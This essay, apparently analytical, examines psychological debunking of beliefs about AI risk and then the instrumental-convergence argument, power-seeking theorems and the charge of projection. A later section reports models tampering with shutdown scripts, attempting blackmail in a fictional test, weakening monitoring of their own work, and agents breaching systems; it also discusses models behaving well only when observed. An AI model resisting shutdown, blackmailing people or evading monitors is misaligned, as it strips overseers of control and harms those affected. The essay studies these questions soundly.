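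C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar who wrote the Narnia books, named a closely related habit in a 1941 essay, which Futility Closet (2023) quotes at length. Lewis's imaginary hero, Ezekiel Bulver, is five years old when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy realizes that he never has to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they became so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism. The word never really caught on, according to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

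Few people in the AI debate are pure Bulverists. LeCun calls effective altruists paranoid, but he also argues that AI progress is too gradual for any system to take over suddenly. Lewis would advise starting with the argument about progress and asking about paranoia only if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

Lewis used a bank balance as an example. If he has done his accounts and believes that he has a lot of money, anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to work through the sum, because studying his state of mind can't tell them.

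That is good advice when the accounts are available to check. But Lewis might have lost them and remember only that the balance was large. A friend who knows that he remembers a large balance every month, in good months and bad, would stop treating his memory as evidence, though she still wouldn't know that he was poor. Lewis went too far in claiming that psychology can never help, because it can show how far to trust someone's word when nobody can check the sum.

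### Rebutting and undercutting reasons

The friend has an undercutting reason to distrust his memory. John Pollock gave the standard account of such reasons. He developed it from earlier work by Roderick Chisholm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Both used the example of something that looks red, and Pollock repeated it in *Justification and Defeat*.

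If a wall looks red, you have a reason to think it is red. If the painter then tells you that she used white paint, you have a rebutting reason, which is evidence that the wall isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting reason. The wall would look red under that lamp whatever its colour, so its appearance is no longer evidence that it is red. It may well be red, though, since red walls also look red in red light.

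Similarly, if Grace discovered that her respondents had picked their numbers by rolling dice, their median of 5% would no longer be evidence of what AI researchers think. But she couldn't conclude that they think the risk is lower than 5%.

People who explain away a belief about AI often treat an undercutting reason as if it were a rebutting one. If a researcher who fears AI is an anxious person, that may be a reason to give her opinion less weight, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Similarly, the fact that a researcher is paid to build AI isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

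### The debunking argument

An argument that uses the origin of a belief to undercut it is called a debunking argument. Kahane gives it two premises and a conclusion:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes a claim.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

If you decide what to believe by tossing a coin, you have no justification for the belief, because the coin has no connection with the facts. Wishes and loyalties are less random, but they can be just as unconnected to the facts. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires what her son does, but would have admired him equally if he had done the opposite.

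The causal premise must show that a process unrelated to the belief's truth explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything that does track the truth. This is a stronger requirement than most critics realize, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but his modest musical talent is no reason to doubt the theory.

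For example, a student might go to her first AI safety meeting because she has a crush on someone who goes there. If she then spends three years studying the arguments, her crush explains why she came across them, but not why she accepts them. Even if the crush initially produced her belief, it might also have led her to look for good reasons, and she may now hold the belief because of those reasons. Kahane contrasts this with rationalization, where the wish that produced the belief also shapes the reasons the person later finds for it. An observer may not be able to tell which of the two has happened.

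The personality studies fall far short of this requirement. If a trait accounts for 4% of the variation in researchers' estimates, other causes, which may include the evidence, account for the other 96%. Kahane thinks a partial influence like this should lower a belief's justification in proportion, so a 4% influence would lower it very little.

A successful debunking argument shows only that a particular person has no good grounds for a belief. Other people may have good grounds for the same belief, and it may be true. Both sides of a dispute can also hold beliefs that deserve debunking. If wishful thinking explained LeCun's calm and a gloomy temperament explained Yampolskiy's alarm, the risk could still be anything between their two estimates.

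Debunking does more damage when people have no further reasons for a belief and have to rely on intuition. Kahane mentions a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick about a machine that could give you a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Philosophers widely agree that it refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure matters, because a life in the machine seems to lack something. Tim Mulgan has pointed out that many undergraduates don't find the example convincing, and that few of these students become philosophers. If so, the agreement among professionals partly reflects who stayed in the subject, much as the concern among AI safety researchers partly reflects who joined the field. Anyone who relied on that agreement would need another argument against hedonism, and there may not be one if the case rests only on the intuition.

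### Oxford or Harvard

The most useful case for thinking about AI researchers comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard knew the same arguments but tended to reject the distinction. Cohen accepted it and suspected he did so because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

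Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning what caused a belief should make a person less confident in it. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The phrase "you only believe that because" doesn't always refer to such an influence. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. "He only worries because he worked at an AI company" could likewise mean that his worry comes from gossip he heard there or from evidence he saw there.

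One possible reply to Cohen is that irrelevant influences never matter. Ronald Dworkin argued that if your reasons are good, you can count it as luck that your upbringing led you to them. Vavova thinks this can't be right. If you learn that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

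She asks the reader to imagine taking part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave so convinced that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later write that the video they showed to half the participants contained subliminal messages that made everyone in that group find the data compelling. They can't tell you which video you saw.

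You should now be less confident, and it would be absurd to reply that you must have seen the harmless video because pet therapy obviously works. Your conviction is even evidence that you saw the other video. If the data would convince only one in five people who saw the harmless video, then a convinced participant has a five in six chance of having seen the other one. The experimenter needn't worry, because although someone may have secretly influenced her too, she has no evidence that this is likely.

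Vavova concludes from such cases that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led you to it. She counts people as mistaken if their belief is false, but also if they are overconfident, unreliable or inconsistent.

Under this principle, whether Cohen should have become less confident in his belief depends on what he thought of the two universities. He had picked Oxford mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he considered Harvard just as good a place to learn philosophy. Students at one of the two were apparently picking up a false belief, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less confident. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic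 than Oxford's, and that students tend to follow charismatic professors, he could reasonably have thought that the Harvard students were more likely to be wrong.

AI researchers are often in Cohen's position. Suppose one of two equally able friends joins a safety fellowship and the other joins an engineering team. Five years later, the first fears an AI takeover and the second finds the idea silly. If each thinks the other's training was as good as her own, both should become less certain. Either could stay confident if she had an independent reason to trust her own group more, such as its members spending more time testing the newest models. But "my colleagues understand the danger and hers don't" isn't an independent reason, because it assumes an answer to the question they disagree about.

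White thinks irrelevant influences should trouble us only because they alert us to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard reject what he believes, and the fact that he might have become one of them gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, everyone would agree, but everyone would still have a reason for doubt. This matters for AI because researchers on both sides might share a bias, such as an exaggerated idea of their field's importance, that comparing the two sides could not reveal.

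Other philosophers hold views in between. Silva (2018) argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that information about a belief's origin can by itself weaken the belief's justification. His example is a theist who learns that she owes her faith to her upbringing and becomes slightly less confident. Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, where such a discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that it can still be a reason to investigate the question again. Most of what we know about AI researchers probably falls into this category. The surveys and personality studies are too weak to show that anyone is wrong, but they could give a researcher a reason to check a premise she has never questioned.

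Some disagreement may also be reasonable. Two scientists with the same evidence could prefer different theories because one cares more about simplicity and the other about explanatory power. Some philosophers think both could be rational, and the same might be true of the forecasters who trusted the historical record and those who trusted theoretical arguments. Vavova points out that people can still violate their own standards. A sceptic who demands a working demonstration before accepting that AI is dangerous should want similarly solid evidence before accepting that it will stay under control. A concerned researcher who accepts a seven-step argument for catastrophe should be willing to accept an equally long argument for a good outcome.

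### Where debunking stops

If an irrelevant influence were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up nearly everything we believe, because upbringing, language and chance encounters affect all our beliefs. Anyone who tries to debunk a belief by pointing to such an influence therefore needs to explain why the same argument doesn't discredit their own views.

In ethics, it has proved difficult to say when the cause of a belief counts against it. Most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggested that people recoil from the push because hand-to-hand violence is ancient and evolution gave us a strong aversion to it. He and Peter Singer used this to argue against trusting such intuitions and in favour of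 doing whatever helps people most. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about other people at all, so an egoist could use the same reasoning to conclude that we should help nobody.

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have extended the argument to moral belief in general. Evolution favours beliefs that help us reproduce, and there seems to be no reason why these should match an independent moral truth. Darwin imagined that if humans had evolved to live like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Kahane concludes that anyone who wants to debunk only some moral beliefs must explain why the argument doesn't debunk the rest too. He adds that the argument applies only if there is an independent truth for our beliefs to track. Philosophers dispute whether there is such a truth about morality, but hardly anyone would dispute that there is one about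 AI takeover, which will either happen or not.

The principle behind a debunking argument may be self-defeating. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2015) considers the principle that we shouldn't hold a belief unless we have independent grounds to expect it to track the truth. We have no such grounds for believing the principle itself, so by its own standard we shouldn't believe it.

Vavova avoids this by separating her principle from a stronger one, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody can meet that demand for all their beliefs at once, because setting aside everything they know would leave them nothing to judge with. Her principle requires people to revise a belief only when they have positive evidence of error, not whenever something might have misled them.

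A popular argument about AI fails because of a problem it shares with Greene's and Singer's argument. It holds that people's fears about superintelligence can only come from temperament or science fiction, because nobody has seen one. But nobody has seen one under reliable human control either, so the argument would discredit the sceptics' 0.1% estimate along with the concerned forecasters' 25%.

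Losing one's reasons for believing in a 25% risk isn't by itself a reason to believe in a 0.1% risk. A sceptic could answer that we should then rely on the historical record, but the two sides disagree about whether it is a good guide to AI.

### A test with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much someone's opinion should count. The likelihood ratio is how often people with a certain disposition accept claims of a given kind when the claims are true, divided by how often they accept them when the claims are false.

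People who accept 90% of alarming claims, true or false, have a ratio of 1, so their agreement is no evidence that a claim is true. If people instead accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, their agreement doubles the odds. Someone who thought a claim was 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) would then think it about 18% likely (odds of 2 to 9).

The table shows what happens to a 10% estimate after one person gives an opinion. The numbers are invented.

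| Disposition | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | 10% becomes, if the person accepts | 10% becomes, if the person rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Fairly discerning | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Easily alarmed | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Hard to alarm | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |

The estimate in the first row stays at 10% rather than falling to zero because an undercutting reason only removes support. The last two rows apply the same reasoning to opposite temperaments. We learn very little when an easily alarmed person is worried or a hard-to-alarm person is calm, because we could have predicted either reaction without knowing anything about AI. Anyone who dismisses the fears of anxious people for this reason should also dismiss the calm of people who are never anxious. Opinions that go against someone's usual disposition are far more informative.

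The effect is much larger in groups. If ten discerning people reach the same conclusion independently, and each of them doubles the odds that it is true, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024 and an estimate of 10% becomes 99%. But if nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement only doubles the odds, and the estimate rises to 18%.

The problem can be worse when you don't know whether the people are discerning. Suppose it is equally likely that all ten are discerning or that all ten are indiscriminate. The agreement of all ten then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.3, the same as one person's agreement. Ten discerning people would unanimously accept a true claim only about 11% of the time, while ten indiscriminate people would unanimously accept any claim, true or false, about 35% of the time, so unanimity makes it more likely that the ten are indiscriminate.

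One way to find out is to check whether a group ever holds views its reputation wouldn't predict. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration did. The concerned participants were slightly less worried than the sceptics about people misusing AI, and the sceptics took the risk from AI over the next thousand years seriously.

The main difficulty is measuring how often a group accepts false claims. That requires a set of claims already known to be true or false, and there are none about AI takeover. The closest substitute is the group's record on shorter-range questions, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that record had no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Critics who call a group biased usually show only that its members often accept the claim. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing how often they would accept it if it were false.

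### The argument and its author

All of this applies when we take someone's word for something, but an argument is different because other people can examine it. Bulver's father was right about the triangle, and anyone with a ruler can confirm it without knowing anything about him. If anyone can check an argument's premises and its conclusion follows from them, its author's anxiety, salary and friends don't matter.

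However, most arguments about AI also contain premises that nobody can check yet. An argument for catastrophe might have only one premise that isn't well established, that governments will ignore the early warnings. A researcher who gives that premise a 50% chance will consider catastrophe ten times as likely as one who gives it 5%, even if they agree on everything else. If neither has evidence for their number, the reader has to decide how far to trust their judgement, so their dispositions become relevant, but only to that premise. A critic who shows that the first researcher is gloomy by nature has a reason to discount the 50%, but not the rest of the argument.

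An author can also mislead readers with premises that are all true. Lewis might list every deposit correctly and forget several withdrawals. Someone who checked each line would find no mistake, but the balance would still be wrong. According to Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning, people search for arguments in a similarly selective way.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are ten arguments for danger and ten against it, all independent and equally strong, and each should change a person's odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who starts at 10% and knows all twenty would stay there. In a community that has found eight of the arguments for danger and only two of those against it, a newcomer who also starts at 10% and weighs them all correctly will end up at 56%. In a community that has found two for and eight against, an equally careful newcomer will end up at 1%. Both have reasoned correctly,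 so they could debate for weeks without finding a mistake in each other's reasoning.

All of the arguments are sound, so the newcomers should exchange reading lists rather than distrust what they have read. They should then ask how hard anyone in either community has looked for arguments that are on neither list. A community may therefore improve its beliefs more by offering a prize for criticism, or by paying someone to argue against its views, than by investigating its members' motives.

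### Questions for critics

Anyone who explains a belief about AI by the psychology, community or interests of the people who hold it should be able to answer these questions:

1. Has the critic dealt with the argument for the belief, or only with the people who make it?
2. Does the influence explain why they hold the belief, or only how they came across the evidence?
3. How often would people under this influence accept the claim if it were true, and how often if it were false?
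4. Can the critic give a reason to distrust them that doesn't assume they are wrong about AI?
5. Which premises rest on their judgement, and has anyone looked equally hard for arguments on the other side?
6. Does the same influence, or a similar one, affect the critic?

A critic might say that a researcher fears AI only because everyone at her safety institute does, or that an engineer dismisses the danger only because everyone in his lab does. Neither complaint addresses an argument about AI. Both people may have chosen their workplaces because of what they already thought, so their colleagues' influence may explain little. Nobody knows how often either group would accept or reject claims about AI's dangers if those claims were false. Each group has probably searched harder for the arguments it likes, but the critic usually has colleagues too, so the same complaint could be made about the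 critic.

Someone who accepts one complaint and rejects the other therefore needs to identify a difference between the groups that can be described without saying which of them is right about AI. Such differences may well exist. One group might have more experience with the newest systems, more to lose by changing its mind, or a better record of admitting mistakes. People could investigate each of these, and the results might favour the institute on one point and the lab on another.

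## Instrumental convergence and the charge of projection

Some critics explain the fear of AI takeover as projection, the habit of attributing one's own traits to something else. On this view, people who expect a superintelligent machine to grab power are really describing themselves, other men or the companies they run. The charge is specific enough to compare with instrumental convergence, the argument it targets.

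### The charge

The best-known version of the charge comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He gave the full argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. Human reasoning comes with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources, he said, because natural selection is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so altruistic that they barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker thought fearing a robot uprising made about as much sense as fearing that jet planes will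 seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They found it understandable that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. But they argued that intelligence no more creates that drive than horns do, and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They speculated that if we had descended from elephants, we might see no link between intelligence and dominance.

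The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attributed the fear of AI to business rather than biology. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from a story Elon Musk told, in which someone asks an AI to pick strawberries and it keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields (reproduced in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI*, 2022). Chiang thought the AI resembled a technology company that pursues growth however much it harms everyone else. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball revived the idea in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which traces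 the fear to the industry's myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" whose special genius makes their inventions so dangerous.

Each version of the charge combines a claim about AI with a claim about people. LeCun and Zador's point that AI has no evolved instincts would matter even if nobody had projected their own motives onto AI. The claims about people are harder to support, since nobody has measured whether concerned researchers are more domineering than sceptics. In Grace's 2023 survey, women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. Pinker and LeCun are men, as are most researchers on both sides, so being male can't explain their disagreement.

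Chiang's explanation also fits poorly with the order of events. Musk runs aggressive companies, but the computer scientist Omohundro and the philosopher Bostrom had published the argument years before Musk made it famous. Even a perfect resemblance between companies and dangerous AI would not settle whether such AI will be built. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that this is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

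Companies may be an example of instrumental convergence. A strawberry grower and a software firm have little in common, but both want cash, good lawyers and friendly regulators. This is only weak evidence about AI, because companies that don't pursue money tend to go bankrupt, so the market selects for those that do, much as evolution selected for survival.

### What the argument assumes

Nothing in the case for instrumental convergence requires a drive to dominate. It has four steps:

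1. A system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
2. Its picture of the world includes itself, and the possibility that someone will switch it off.
3. For most goals, the system can achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources.
4. Unless the goal itself gives it a reason to accept shutdown, the system therefore has a reason to avoid it.

Ordinary chess programs illustrate both the argument and its limits. Programs with very different styles of play all protect their queens because a queen helps them win, though nobody designed them to value queens for their own sake. But no chess program protects its power supply, because its calculations cover only the board, so the second step of the argument fails. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, can also make plans about the switch.

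Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from it that a clever machine needn't want power for its own sake. Bostrom would agree, but he thinks the machine might want power as a means to some other goal. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that Pinker misses this when he writes of an "alpha-male lust for domination", and one wondered whether he had ever read about instrumental convergence.

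That isn't quite fair, since Pinker has discussed machines that do harm without any such lust. In Popular Science he considers an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns everything, including our bodies, into paper clips. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what people mean, and he writes that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

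Pinker was largely right about comprehension, because current language models usually understand what people mean. But by his own distinction, understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it, as a con artist understands his victim's wishes. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, since people do test their machines and can correct a bad goal that shows up in tests. It applies less well to a system that can detect that it is being tested and has a reason to behave until the test is over.

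### Four outcomes and a theorem

Suppose an AI can end up in one of four outcomes. If it lets people shut it down, it gets the first, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other three. If we know nothing about its goal, each outcome is equally likely to be the one that serves the goal best. Staying on is then the best choice three times in four. The AI has more ways to achieve its goal while it is running, even though it places no value on survival. If a running AI could choose among 99 outcomes, staying on would be best 99 times in 100.

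Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Sometimes one move leads to a set of options, and another leads to a matching set plus some extra ones. They proved that, if the agent cares enough about the distant future, the move with more options earns more reward in the long run under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

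"Most" here refers to the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. If the rewards in the example are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and in the other 18 the AI does best by staying on. Any four different numbers would give the same result, so the theorem doesn't assume that goals are greedy or aggressive, though it does treat all 24 assignments alike.

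Developers don't treat all goals alike, because training is meant to make some more likely than others. If training made shutdown 27 times as likely to be the best outcome as any one of the three alternatives, staying on would be best only 3 times in 30, or 10%. But with 99 alternatives and the same training, staying on would be best 99 times in 126, or 79%. A slight preference for obedience might therefore be enough for a simple machine but not for one with many options. Reliably training an AI to prefer shutdown whenever people ask for it would avoid the problem, however many options the AI had.

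The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. If shutting down today, tomorrow and next week are three separate outcomes, the AI has three options whether it shuts down or stays on, and its reason to stay on disappears. A running machine can plausibly bring about a wider range of outcomes than one that is switched off, but the figure of three quarters applies only to this example.

Unlike real AI systems, Turner's agents also always find the best possible policy and see everything in their small worlds. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about the systems that training produces. And an agent can keep its options open without taking any from humans. For example, a cleaning robot has more options when it stays on than when it is off, and its owner may want it on.

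### Philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim by using decision theory to work out how a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave more choices for later, as in the example with four outcomes, and towards keeping its current desires, as Bostrom had predicted.

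It would also lean towards choices that leave less to chance. If it had to choose between ten certain outcomes and a gamble over a hundred, the gamble would be worth the average of its hundred outcomes, which will usually be middling, and at least one of the ten certain outcomes would almost always be better. This preference could count either for or against fighting humanity. A fight would leave a great deal to chance, but so might depending on humans to keep the machine running.

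Gallow found no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Even a real tendency can make little difference. If an agent has a thousand possible plans and instrumental reasoning makes one of them five times as likely as before, its probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.5%. But Gallow's results assume that an agent's desires are random and independent of each other. An AI company is more likely to build a system that wants to finish large projects, and such a system would have obvious uses for money and computers.

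David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that although more resources may help with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that an agent would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control. Most people would be better off with more money, but very few rob banks, because they have other values, they might get caught, and a salary is usually enough for what they want. A concerned researcher could reasonably reply that a machine might lack those other values and be much harder to catch. But that reply adds premises about the machine's values and abilities, which no theorem about options can establish.

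Arepo (2026) goes further than either philosopher in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arepo argues that the concept is too murky to yield real predictions and belongs to a class of sweeping forecasts, made before there was any evidence, that have rarely come true. According to the post, safety researchers nevertheless rely heavily on the concept when predicting takeover. Arepo quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair".

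The title overstates the case. The example with four outcomes is coherent, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But Arepo is right that people rely heavily on the idea. The post describes the usual argument as a claim that the best outcomes for "arbitrary agents" are unlikely to leave humans in control. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful is hardly an arbitrary agent, so someone has to show that the conclusion still applies to it.

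### Where projection could matter

The charge of projection therefore fails against the conditional argument. A system that meets the conditions has a reason to resist shutdown, and it would have that reason even if Omohundro himself had craved power.

But the argument assumes that trained systems will resemble goal-directed agents of this kind, which nobody has proved. Projection could affect how plausible people find that assumption, because humans see goals very easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as if they were alive. People who see a triangle as a bully could also see a program that writes fluent English as ambitious.

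A critic who cites this tendency has to explain why it would affect some researchers more than others. Almost everyone sees a bully in the film, so the tendency may push all researchers in the same direction without causing them to disagree. Everyone would still have a reason to distrust their first impression that an AI wants something.

People also disagree about whether safety requires humanlike motives. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with very alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. His essay is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If Carlsmith is right, a person could believe AI systems are strange, goal-directed agents and still expect people to control them.

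### What models have done

Since 2025 researchers have been able to watch how models behave when someone is about to switch them off. Palisade Research gave several models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of the models, most notably OpenAI's o3, tampered with the shutdown program so that they could continue. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and many tried to blackmail him. OpenAI has since described agents that took routine instructions as permission and weakened the monitoring of their own work, and it had no satisfying explanation.

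These results admit at least three explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model pursues a goal | It resists less when shutdown no longer interferes with its task, and finds new methods when someone blocks the old ones |
| The model imitates humans or fictional machines | Its behaviour depends on the role it is playing, and it may resist even when this achieves nothing |
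| The test produces the behaviour | The resistance disappears when the instructions are clear and the situation is realistic |

Test design accounts for some of the resistance to shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once they told the models that shutdown took priority over the task. Before that, the models had conflicting instructions, and finishing the problems was one way to obey. But Palisade later found that some models still resisted, though less often, after quite explicit instructions. The models it tested also resisted more when told that they would never run again. That seems better explained by the many descriptions of the fear of death in their training text than by a goal of finishing the mathematics alone.

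Imitation also weakens LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution. Although a language model did not evolve, it could pick up evolved human habits of self-protection from the text it learns from. If it does, someone who expected machines to act like ambitious humans might be partly right, though not for the reason Omohundro gave.

Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training might leave a model with a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. The model might also be very good at well-defined tasks such as hacking but very bad at judging whether a larger plan could succeed. It could then carry out dangerous steps in a hopeless plan. Taylor thinks this danger would arrive earlier than the danger from a machine that seeks power rationally, because a rational machine would wait until it had a chance of winning.

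Some forces also push AI towards cooperation. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI to domestic animals, because developers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive, and they mostly want friendly ones. This is a better argument than pointing out that AI did not evolve, since it identifies something that makes AI cooperative. But customers can only choose among the behaviours they see, so they would also keep a system that was friendly under observation and behaved differently elsewhere.

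The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 produced a similar dispute. Even if LeCun is right that the agents were only doing what people had asked of them, instrumental convergence could explain why they broke into another company. The concept applies when an agent has a task and a useful means of completing it, even if the agent isn't rebelling. Arepo thinks the concept explains the attack poorly and would prefer a framework based more closely on how models work.

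Yudkowsky (2026) offers another explanation in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*. Using the newest models had led him to think that the part of an AI that talks to people and apologizes for its mistakes doesn't control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The Soviets would have been wrong to infer Germany's plans from his manner. If the analogy holds, a model's friendly conversation is poor evidence about what it will do as an agent. But the analogy also implies that the part doing the work has something like a government's intentions, and an attack by a few agents can't show that it has any.

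Others think that asking about an AI agent's motives distracts from the damage it does. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as a mundane danger, made worse by the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god". Whether the agent had a goal hardly matters to the patients whose data were at risk, but it matters a great deal for predicting takeover, because an agent that pursues a goal will look for another way in when someone closes the first one.

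These records don't settle the dispute, but evidence of this kind can. Whether a model edits a shutdown program doesn't depend on who is watching, and a sceptic can repeat a concerned researcher's experiment with clearer instructions, as Google DeepMind's team effectively did. Temperament can still influence which tests people design and how they describe the results. But people who disagree about what a result means can change one feature of the experiment and run it again, which they couldn't do with Omohundro's imaginary robot.

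### Sceptics can project too

The charge of projection can also be made against people who doubt the risk. According to CoinGeek, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. A scientist who spends his days among other scientists might easily come to think of intelligence as harmless. Pinker's self-sacrificing shmoos could likewise reflect a professor's own peaceable temperament.

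Einstein is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, but not to instrumental convergence. In August 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support research on uranium, because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He had no wish to rule anyone, but he turned to one of the most powerful governments in the world because it could help him achieve something he cared about.

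Sceptics may also project their experience of software. For decades programs did what their code specified, and people could fix or close any that went wrong. In Popular Science Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and constantly adjust. LeCun and Zador promise in Scientific American that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". Many of Field's respondents likewise saw AI as a tool. But developers train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they then have to find out what it does, so experience with earlier software may be a poor guide.

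In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson suggests another cause. He thinks many of his academic colleagues may be "so conditioned by the broken promises of previous decades" that they would laugh at fears of AI even as a killer robot rebuilt itself in front of them. Researchers who have lived through several waves of hype have good reason to doubt the next one. Their doubt becomes a problem only if it persists despite evidence that this wave is different.

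All this is as speculative as the charge against concerned researchers and refutes just as little. Some of the claims about the technology in Pinker's 2018 essay were wrong, which is a better objection because readers can check it without a theory about his personality. He wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, although DeepMind and OpenAI already had that aim.

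A psychologist could also measure projection directly by giving AI researchers the record of a program that works around an obstacle, telling half that a language model produced it and half that an ordinary script did. Concerned researchers would be reading too much into the behaviour if they saw intentions whichever description they were given, and sceptics would be reading too little into it if they saw only a malfunction either way, even when the program kept finding new ways around the obstacle. No such study seems to exist.

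### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Pinker and Alexander argued about AI and about each other. On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

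In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, arguing that such contests reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He apologized for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever calling him paranoid. He stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, and added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

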